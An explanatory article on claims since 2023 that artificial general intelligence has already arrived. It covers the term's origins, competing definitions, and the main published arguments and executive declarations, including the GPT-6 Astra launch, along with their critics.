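# Claims that artificial general intelligence has already arrived, and who could rule on them

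## What people mean when they say AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level intellectual ability. Researchers have never agreed on a much more precise definition. Since 2023, some researchers, executives and investors have said that such systems already exist, while others have looked at the same systems and disagreed.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).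 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and complained of the "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Governments had no ruling to offer either, because the American review of new models is voluntary and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

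Nearly all the systems in dispute are large language models or products built around one. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model until it predicts the next word of a text well, and in the process the model learns grammar and a good deal about the world. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

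A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and its successor o3 are the standard examples. The extra steps take time and computing power, and they help most in mathematics, programming and other work where a first guess is often wrong.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. It has to keep to a goal through many decisions, corrections and tool uses, whereas a chatbot may need only one good answer to one prompt. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats multi-step tasks as relevant to AGI for this reason.

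### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), identifies this as the original use. The people who later popularized the term had not heard of his use of it.

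In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought too much effort was going into single tasks like this ("narrow AI") and wanted to return to the original goal of a broadly capable machine. One of them, Ben Goertzel, was preparing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", but he thought that title was too controversial. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the alternatives less.

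Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that the name "AGI" was pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the circle using it was wasting effort on frivolous aims, though some of those aims later helped the whole field. People in the circle also struggled to be taken seriously. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people considered anyone who talked of building thinking machines "a nutcase". As late as August 2010, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, hesitated at a conference podium before saying "AGI", according to an article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' site.

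Legg was another of DeepMind's founders. The term spread from a group of outsiders into corporate planning through DeepMind and then OpenAI. In *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal counted 29 companies that used "AGI", "superintelligence" or a close variant in American securities filings between January 2023 and October 2026, and 21 of them first did so after June 2025. Some government strategies also mention AGI, and Mitchell points out that the choice of definition could change how those policies apply.

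The meaning of "AGI" changed as the term spread. Goertzel's circle expected machines to surpass the human level, since in his view that level is "an arbitrary point", and they used a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for anything beyond it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious. By late 2026 some executives had switched to saying "superintelligence". Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk saying "super intelligence" on earnings calls where they used to say "AI", about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same substitution.

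### Four families of definition

The most permissive definition requires only generality, the breadth of tasks that a system can take on, including tasks for which nobody trained it. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the day already were AGI. On this view, a system can be an AGI while doing many of its tasks badly. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but object that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet good enough to be called AGI.

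A second family of definitions, including Legg and Goertzel's, counts a machine as AGI if it can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Older tests also required physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell the common definitions then moved away from the physical world, until AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

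That still leaves open which tasks and which people, and the answers greatly affect how hard the standard is to meet. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, defined AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* in November 2026 as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. Experts are much harder to match than people in general. Mollick judged that Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, "almost" met his definition. He attributed the shortfall to jaggedness, the pattern in which a system excels at some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones.

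OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system must do better than people, not just as well, at most of the work that people pay for, and without someone directing each step. The word "most" is ambiguous, since it could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Physical work such as plumbing and nursing is economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not have such work in mind. They also object that some parts of intelligence have no clear price, and that a definition based on economic value seems to require that someone deploy the system, even though law or caution might keep a capable machine out of use.

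OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. In 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets as a shift from AGI to present-day questions. The charter's wording still stands, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out. The newsletter adds that OpenAI has a test fairly close to that wording, GDPval, which sets tasks from 44 occupations, but left it out of the launch materials for Astra. Even a high GDPval score would not satisfy the charter's definition, because the tasks are single assignments rather than jobs held over months.

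In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at any particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Murray Shanahan, a philosopher and computer scientist, defines AGI somewhat similarly, as an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

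Chollet's idea led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a series of tests that the organisation ARC Prize now runs. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal. Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize cautions against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. If AGI is defined by the ability to learn, one reason for caution is that working out a game in one sitting differs from continual learning, which means acquiring new skills after training has ended and keeping them.

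### Generality and performance

"Levels of AGI" scores a system separately on generality, meaning the breadth of tasks it can do, and performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people. Morris and colleagues judge both by what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it, so consciousness is not a criterion. They do not require a body, but they do require the ability to learn new skills, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance.

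To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. From the Competent level up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares the system only with people fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | General systems placed there in September 2023 | Definitions of AGI that fit the level |
|---|---|---|---|
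| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None | Legg; Shanahan |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None | OpenAI's charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | None | Usually called superintelligence |

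The table rates models that their makers have since replaced several times, so its placements don't show what level the systems of 2026 have reached. Even in 2023, "Levels of AGI" called the placements approximate. That year's chatbots reached the Competent level at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy, so the paper rated them Emerging overall.

The last column may be the most useful part, because two people can both say "AGI" and mean systems three levels apart. The paper's own terms are somewhat ambiguous too. Its lowest level is called "Emerging AGI", so a reader could cite it to show that ChatGPT was already a kind of AGI, or that what most people meant by the term was still missing.

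Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They did not list the tasks, and they declined to say what share of them a system must pass, beyond guessing that it would be very high and probably less than 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They did offer a rule of evidence, which makes a level easier to deny than to grant. Testers can deny that a system has reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. To grant the level, they have to keep adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice.

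### One imagined system, four verdicts

Suppose an accounting firm rents an AI system. The system attempts any task the staff give it in words or pictures, from a Portuguese contract to a wedding speech. It does as well as the median adult who has the skill on nine in ten of the cognitive tasks people try. But when it is left to work alone on a client's books for a week, it makes so many small errors by the second day that someone has to step in. It also needs several thousand practice runs to master a new in-house ledger program that a new clerk masters in an afternoon.

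This system is an AGI if generality is the only standard, despite its trouble with the client's books. It probably also qualifies if the standard is matching people, since half of all skilled adults do no better. But a strict judge could count learning the ledger program among the things that people can typically do, and reject it. The system fails the standard in OpenAI's charter both because it needs supervision and because median performance is not "outperforming". It also fails Chollet's standard, and writing more wedding speeches would not change that.

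If the developer fixed the bookkeeping so that the system could work alone for months and beat most professionals at most paid work, it would meet the charter's standard. It would still fail Chollet's if each new skill took thousands of runs. A different machine that knew little but learned the ledger program in ten minutes would do well by Chollet's standard and fail the charter's. People using different standards could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

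### Arrival claims, forecasts and eras

An arrival claim is a claim that an existing system is already AGI, while a forecast is a prediction that AGI will come later. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made a forecast when he said in June 2025 that AGI was possible shortly after 2030, a remark that Caporal cites alongside Huang's declaration. The two require different evidence. A forecaster can point to trends and ask the listener to wait, but someone who makes an arrival claim is saying that the system can be examined now.

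Claims about an "AGI era" are harder to examine because one system's failure on one test need not refute them. Brockman wrote that the era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", so his claim doesn't depend on a particular model. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls this a historical claim and compares it to the way people date the smartphone era from around the first smartphone, even though that phone couldn't do most of what phones do today.

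Someone who says that an AGI era has begun can also cite the achievements of several systems. Shortly after the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up, all of this work counts towards the claim that an AGI era has begun, but, as the AGI Society observes, only Astra's part counts towards the claim that Astra is AGI.

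## The published arguments that AGI already exists

Many claims that AGI has arrived are only a sentence or two long because they were made on stage or in a post. Two are long enough to examine in detail. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay in the magazine Noema in October 2023, and four academics published a Comment in the journal Nature in February 2026. An earlier Microsoft paper about GPT-4 stopped just short of claiming that AGI had arrived, but its testing methods matter for judging the later arguments.

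### Microsoft's tests of GPT-4

Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research, and his colleagues had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. After several months with the model, they published the 155-page paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in March 2023.

Bubeck's team couldn't rely on the usual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test GPT-4. He gave two reasons in an interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). First, the team didn't know exactly what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, and that text might have included the questions. Google had planted a code in its test suite BIG-bench to catch this kind of leak, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Second, the benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4.

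Exams for people had a different fault, which was that they didn't test abilities every human candidate could be assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. But interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember the conversation the next day, and GPT-4 would not have remembered it.

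The researchers made up tasks whose answers were unlikely to be online. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for the diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but it had the horn, the tail and the other parts of a unicorn, and Bubeck was confident that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ before. The team then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to make the program draw a unicorn again, which it did, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The repair is better evidence than the drawing, because a model that had only memorised a unicorn would have had more trouble working out where the horn belonged.

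Other tasks combined things that people rarely combine. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter to Gandhi's wife, in his voice, supporting an electron for president of the United States. It explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, with the eggs in three rows on the book and the laptop on the eggs. It wrote a program that estimated a person's risk of diabetes from details such as age, weight and blood tests. Most of these combinations probably aren't common online, though their parts are. Bubeck and his colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023).

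Bubeck considered GPT-4 a step towards AGI and was fairly specific about what it still lacked. His interviewer suggested distinguishing AGI in lower-case letters, meaning intelligence that is becoming more general, from AGI in capitals, meaning the field's grand goal. Bubeck put GPT-4 in lower case. He was happy to call it general intelligence because it could discuss and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. But it had no memory from one session to the next and could not easily learn new concepts, so a user who taught it a new software tool one day had to explain the tool again the next. He thought that with memory and learning it would count as AGI in capitals. He did not require it to have a body, and he dismissed the idea that a general intelligence must cope with every environment or make the best possible decisions, because people do neither.

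Bubeck also described plain failures. In his favourite, GPT-4 had to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which comes to 588, to alter the total in a particular way. If the new total has to be 591, for example, trying the digits in turn shows that changing the 7 in "3 × 7" to an 8 works. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random, then made further mistakes to support its wrong answer. It also misstated where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport. And it could not prove theorems that people don't know how to prove, which Bubeck thought would be an unambiguous demonstration. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 would meet that condition if it holds up, but it would not provide the memory and learning that he also wanted.

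"Sparks" has obvious limits as evidence. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in the report carried by Deccan Herald that the paper calls its own approach subjective and informal. He saw the paper as an example of companies using the research format for public relations. Outside experts couldn't check the claims because the team had tested an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft said was more powerful than the public one. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, said they chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

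A more basic limit is that one good answer to a strange request shows that a system can do a task at least once, but not how often it would succeed. "Sparks" therefore supports a claim about breadth much better than one about reliability. The first full argument that AGI had arrived depended mainly on breadth.

### Generality as the threshold

Seven months later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed outright that AGI existed, referring to ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude as they stood in 2023. They acknowledged that these models invented scholarly citations and court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple arithmetic wrong. But in their view, removing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

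Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the AI models of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them depending on a condition. Earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer lacked that flexibility. Today's computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, and they have far more memory, yet people now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect that decades from now people will likewise recognise the 2023 models as the first AGI, despite their shortcomings.

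The comparison explains their idea of a threshold but supports it less than it may seem to. Mathematicians can prove that a machine with loops, conditional instructions and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can. No comparable theorem shows that a language model can do everything an intelligent being can do. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Alan Turing, who developed the mathematics of universal computing machines, would have applied the same idea of universality to intelligence.

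The essay lists five ways in which the models were general:

- They could discuss any topic that people had written about online.
- They could do many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating, making decisions and handling customer support.
- The popular ones worked with images as well as text, and in principle the same method could handle any kind of sensory input or movement.
- They conversed in dozens of languages and could translate between pairs of languages for which the training data held no example translations.
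- They could pick up a new task from instructions in the prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning.

The whole essay depends on in-context learning, in which a system picks up a task from what the user has just written. Machine learning systems normally acquire skills during training, which changes their internal numbers, but in-context learning leaves those numbers fixed. The user may give a few worked examples ("few-shot" learning) or only a description ("zero-shot"). One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", meaning pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "wet" and "dry". The model doesn't need training on equiantonyms, since the definition is in the request.

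An engineer could, at least in principle, achieve the other kinds of generality by training one system on a very long list of topics, tasks and languages, but the system would still do only what the engineer had thought to include. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say this makes even a system trained on many tasks at once narrow. In-context learning extends a system's range beyond what its developers put into training to whatever a user can describe, including tasks nobody foresaw.

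"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" describes general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard", not a yes-or-no matter, but also claims that the models have crossed a threshold. The two claims are compatible because scores can rise gradually, while handling an open-ended set of tasks differs in kind from handling a fixed one.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" makes a narrower claim about performance than its title suggests. It says that the models can competently do nearly any information task that people can do, if the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. This excludes plumbing, and perhaps comforting a friend. "Competently" is also open to dispute, because Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots below their Competent level overall.

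### Why others would not agree

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued that AGI had arrived, gave four reasons why hardly anyone else said so, and they partly shared one of them, scepticism about tests. A person who passes a law exam can probably do a range of related things that the exam left out, but a model whose developers tuned it to the exam's question types may not be able to. They said outright that the models of 2023 were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors. The way examiners score a test can also mislead. Small models get every five-digit sum wrong and large ones get most right, which looks like a sudden leap in ability, but the improvement turns out to be gradual if the test includes easier sums and gives partial credit. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted better tests and thought some were on the way.

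Another reason is loyalty to rival theories. For decades many researchers believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to logical rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that language models have "ineradicable defects", and Gary Marcus argued that a robust system needs machinery for handling symbols. The authors reply that neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models, can learn symbolic representations for themselves, and that a network can in theory approximate any function that a computer can compute. But the theoretical existence of such a network doesn't show that training on internet text will produce it.

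They also suspect a wish to keep something special for humanity, and in that context they discuss the view that a general intelligence must be conscious or have feelings. Nobody knows how to test a machine for consciousness, and a model's statements about its own consciousness depend on how its makers tuned it. They leave consciousness out of the definition because whether a model is conscious would not change how well it does any task.

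The remaining reason is economic worry. The authors suggest that some people deny that the systems are intelligent because they fear what intelligent systems would do to jobs and wealth. That confuses what AGI is with what it ought to be. The authors would prefer a direct argument about who gains and who loses.

Explaining why people resist a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is true. Chomsky could be attached to a theory and also be right. The essay's distinction between prescriptive and empirical criticism is more useful. A prescriptive critic says that a system must work in a certain way as well as pass the test, while an empirical critic predicts that a certain method won't succeed. For example, the objection that Deep Blue wasn't really playing chess, because it searched through huge numbers of positions instead of thinking as a person does, is prescriptive. The prediction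 that a searching machine would never beat a world champion was empirical, and Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism, which demands that a system work in a particular way, because they think passing the test should be sufficient. If a system passes and still seems to lack something, the critic should improve the test. They welcome empirical criticism, which predicts that a method will fail, because it helps direct research, but they consider it refuted once a system passes a well-made test. This reply works well against critics who insist on symbols. It doesn't answer critics like Morris and colleagues, who make neither criticism and say only that current systems aren't yet good enough at enough things.

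Set out as premises and a conclusion, the 2023 argument goes like this:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do an open-ended range of tasks with some competence, including tasks that nobody trained it for. It need not match skilled people at most of them. (The argument depends on this premise.)
2. In-context learning lets the frontier models of 2023 take on nearly any information task that a user can describe in words.
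3. The models do these tasks competently, though with mistakes.
4. How a system works inside, and whether it is conscious, have no bearing on whether it is generally intelligent.
5. Therefore the frontier models of 2023 are AGI.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" is hard to resist for anyone who accepts that generality suffices, but it offers little to anyone who doesn't. It appeals to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", and to the example of ENIAC. A reader who already thinks that AGI means matching skilled adults can agree that the models were broad and still say that they weren't AGI.

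### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

In 2026 Agüera y Arcas restated the case and explained why narrow training might produce broad abilities. He told Musser that a language model, though trained on the single task of predicting the next word, differs from a chess program because language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a method for solving it would also yield a method for all the others. On this view, predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

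Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. In people, the two are at least partly separate, since some patients with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Current models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly, which extends their range.

In his Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck had described an experiment that supports the same view. One neural network trained only on systems of linear equations with three unknowns, and another trained on the same equations plus the text of Wikipedia. The second network did much better, even though it had more to learn. It could still solve systems with four or five unknowns, while the first failed. Bubeck thought that varied data forces a network to find more general principles, and he rejected the explanation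 that the second network had simply read Wikipedia's article on linear equations. Earlier in the interview he had suggested that only intelligence could make sense of all the data used to train GPT-4, but he called this a hypothesis that might take years or decades to check.

The experiment is evidence that training on varied text helps with at least one other skill. "Complete" is a much stronger word, because it implies that no skill is out of reach. The restatement also moves the arrival of AGI back to the first large language models, which Agüera y Arcas counts as general even though they were barely articulate. This is consistent, but it makes the premise that generality is enough even harder to accept, because few of the people now arguing about AGI have a barely articulate program in mind.

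### Judging machines as people judge one another

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on the ethics and policy of AI. Nature published the article as a Comment, so it is an opinion piece, not a peer-reviewed study.

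The four start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They don't try to make it exact. Passages in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, and in Daily Nous show them working from real and imaginary cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, however good its arithmetic. Any exact boundary would be arbitrary, but a new case can still be compared with the clear ones. The four set aside the view, held by some thinkers, that even humans lack general intelligence.

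This method lets them ask what general intelligence does not require, and Erika Johnson, who wrote about the Comment for the authors' university, lists four things. The first is perfection, since few people know everything even about their own speciality. The second is mastery of every kind of task, which no person has. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The third is working as a human mind does, because the brain is only one way to organise thought. The fourth is surpassing people, and Chen thinks the debate often goes wrong by confusing general intelligence with superintelligence. Bubeck had made part of the same point in 2023, when he dismissed universality and optimality as requirements.

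According to the Comment, general intelligence requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within them. A system is compared with an individual person, so it doesn't have to match both the best physicist at physics and the best translator at translation, which no single human does.

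The evidence comes in three tiers of rising difficulty. A system meets the Turing-test tier if it has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test in 2025. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiad competitions, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to Johnson, the authors hold that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers and don't need to meet the third, because very few people have ever made a revolutionary discovery.

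The authors argue that people should infer intelligence in artificial systems from this evidence, as they do with one another. If a new neighbour chats about the news, helps with a tax form and sees why a joke is funny, people conclude that she is generally intelligent without asking for a scan of her brain. They infer it "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", in the Comment's words. The authors say that no single test settles the matter for a person or an artificial system, but that the evidence adds up. They add that there is already more evidence of this kind for language models than anyone demands of a person.

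The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying at Daily Nous, identified this as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the observations, as a doctor infers measles from a fever and a rash. Such an inference doesn't require a full account of the mechanism. That helps the argument, because nobody has such an account for language models. Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

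The authors also reply to ten objections, reported between Daily Nous and Johnson: that language models only recombine patterns from their training text, lack a model of the world, understand only words, have no bodies, lack agency, have no sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate, fall short of commercial demands such as profitability, and have an alien kind of intelligence. In several replies, the authors ask whether a person with the same shortcoming would count as unintelligent. People have false memories and cognitive biases, for example, so the authors don't think hallucination disqualifies a machine.

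The 2026 argument, then, is this:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
2. People rightly credit one another with general intelligence because it best explains broad and competent behaviour, and they do so without looking inside anyone's head.
3. Whatever licenses this inference for people licenses it for machines. (The argument depends on this premise.)
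4. Current language models show at least the breadth and competence that lead people to credit one another with general intelligence.
5. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Strictly, this conclusion is about general intelligence, but the authors also present it as a conclusion about AGI. A short response, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes them for switching from one term to the other. Their conclusion fits definitions of AGI that require a machine to match people at cognitive tasks. It leaves open whether a language model can outperform people at most paid work without supervision, which is what OpenAI's charter requires. The authors reject such economic standards because they regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it.

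### What the later argument gains

The Comment addresses the main weakness of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay, which had little to offer readers who thought a broad but unreliable system wasn't good enough. Chen and colleagues agree that breadth isn't enough and require depth as well. By 2026 they could cite gold-medal mathematics, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had to acknowledge bad arithmetic.

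The Comment also relies less on any single test than the 2023 essay does. The essay argues that a system has answered its critics if it passes a well-made test, but acknowledges that some existing tests were poor. The Comment treats each result as one piece of evidence among many, so learning that a model had seen some exam questions during training would weaken its case but not defeat it.

The Comment improves on the 2023 essay by addressing objections one at a time, where the essay often turned to the objectors' motives. But it still attributes part of the disagreement to "anthropocentric biases". A commenter at Daily Nous objected that a compelling argument wouldn't need remarks about the people who disagree with it.

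The standard of comparison is not entirely consistent, though. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, pointed out that the authors define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to ask for tasks that involve a body. A commenter at Leiter Reports objected that the authors excuse a model from matching specialists because no human masters every field, but no human has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. The commenter would expect a person with those resources to do at least as well, and compared the exercise to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird and announcing "we achieved flight". The authors could reply that resources affect how impressive an ability is, not whether the system has it. That seems right, but it makes the claim that models have already done more than we ask of people somewhat less impressive.

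The expert tier has a more serious problem, which writers had already described in 2023. People assume that a mathematical olympiad medallist can add because they know which abilities usually accompany that skill in a person, but they don't know which accompany it in a language model. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level problems and still make primary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave much the same warning about law exams. GPT-4 is long out of date, but in November 2026 Ethan Mollick was still attributing the shortfall of the newest models to jaggedness.

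Evidence about easy tasks as well as hard ones could meet this worry, but it would not satisfy Maudlin, who rejects the premise that the inference carries over from people to machines. He argues at Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A person's behaviour comes from a normal human brain, while a language model's comes from a system that a large team of engineers built. He thinks this difference can make the inference sound for the person and unsound for the machine even when the two behave alike, so good answers alone would not be enough, however many there were.

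## Declarations about reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

Few of the people who have declared since late 2024 that AGI exists have argued for it at as much length as Chen and colleagues. Some gave a personal judgement without a standard. Others offered a working definition and said that current systems met it. By August 2026, people at OpenAI were also suggesting that an "AGI era" had begun. Refuting each kind of claim would require different evidence, and some speakers combined them.

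| Date | Speaker | System meant | Standard given | Qualification | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Vahid Kazemi, OpenAI | o1 and earlier models | Better than most humans at most tasks | Not better than any human at any task | Working definition |
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, economist | o3 | None ("I know it when I see it") | Makes errors; others may refuse the word | Personal judgement |
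| January 2026 | Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, Sequoia Capital | Long-horizon agents, starting with coding agents | The ability to figure things out | Agents still fail | Working definition |
| February 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | None named | None | "Spiritual", not literal; breakthroughs still needed | Personal judgement |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI agents | An agent makes an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars | No chance that 100,000 agents could build Nvidia | Working definition |
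| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | The models of the time | Almost any intellectual task at a computer | Only "70 to 80% there" | Not yet an arrival claim |
| August 2026 | Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | None named | None | Society "may" have crossed the threshold | Historical period |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman | Astra, its predecessor or its successor | None | Readers should decide for themselves | Personal judgement and historical period |
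| September 2026 | Jensen Huang | Astra | None | None | Personal judgement |

Nearly all these speakers had a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the models, Sequoia invests in AI companies and Nvidia supplies the chips.

### Judgements without a standard

Cowen declared o3 to be AGI on the day OpenAI released it, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He told readers to ask the model many questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said that he knew AGI when he saw it.

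His follow-up on Marginal Revolution, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), gave some of the questions he had in mind, including why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones and how President Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen thought that even human experts struggled with such questions, and that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. He conceded that o3 made mistakes and that quite simple questions could trick it, and said he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

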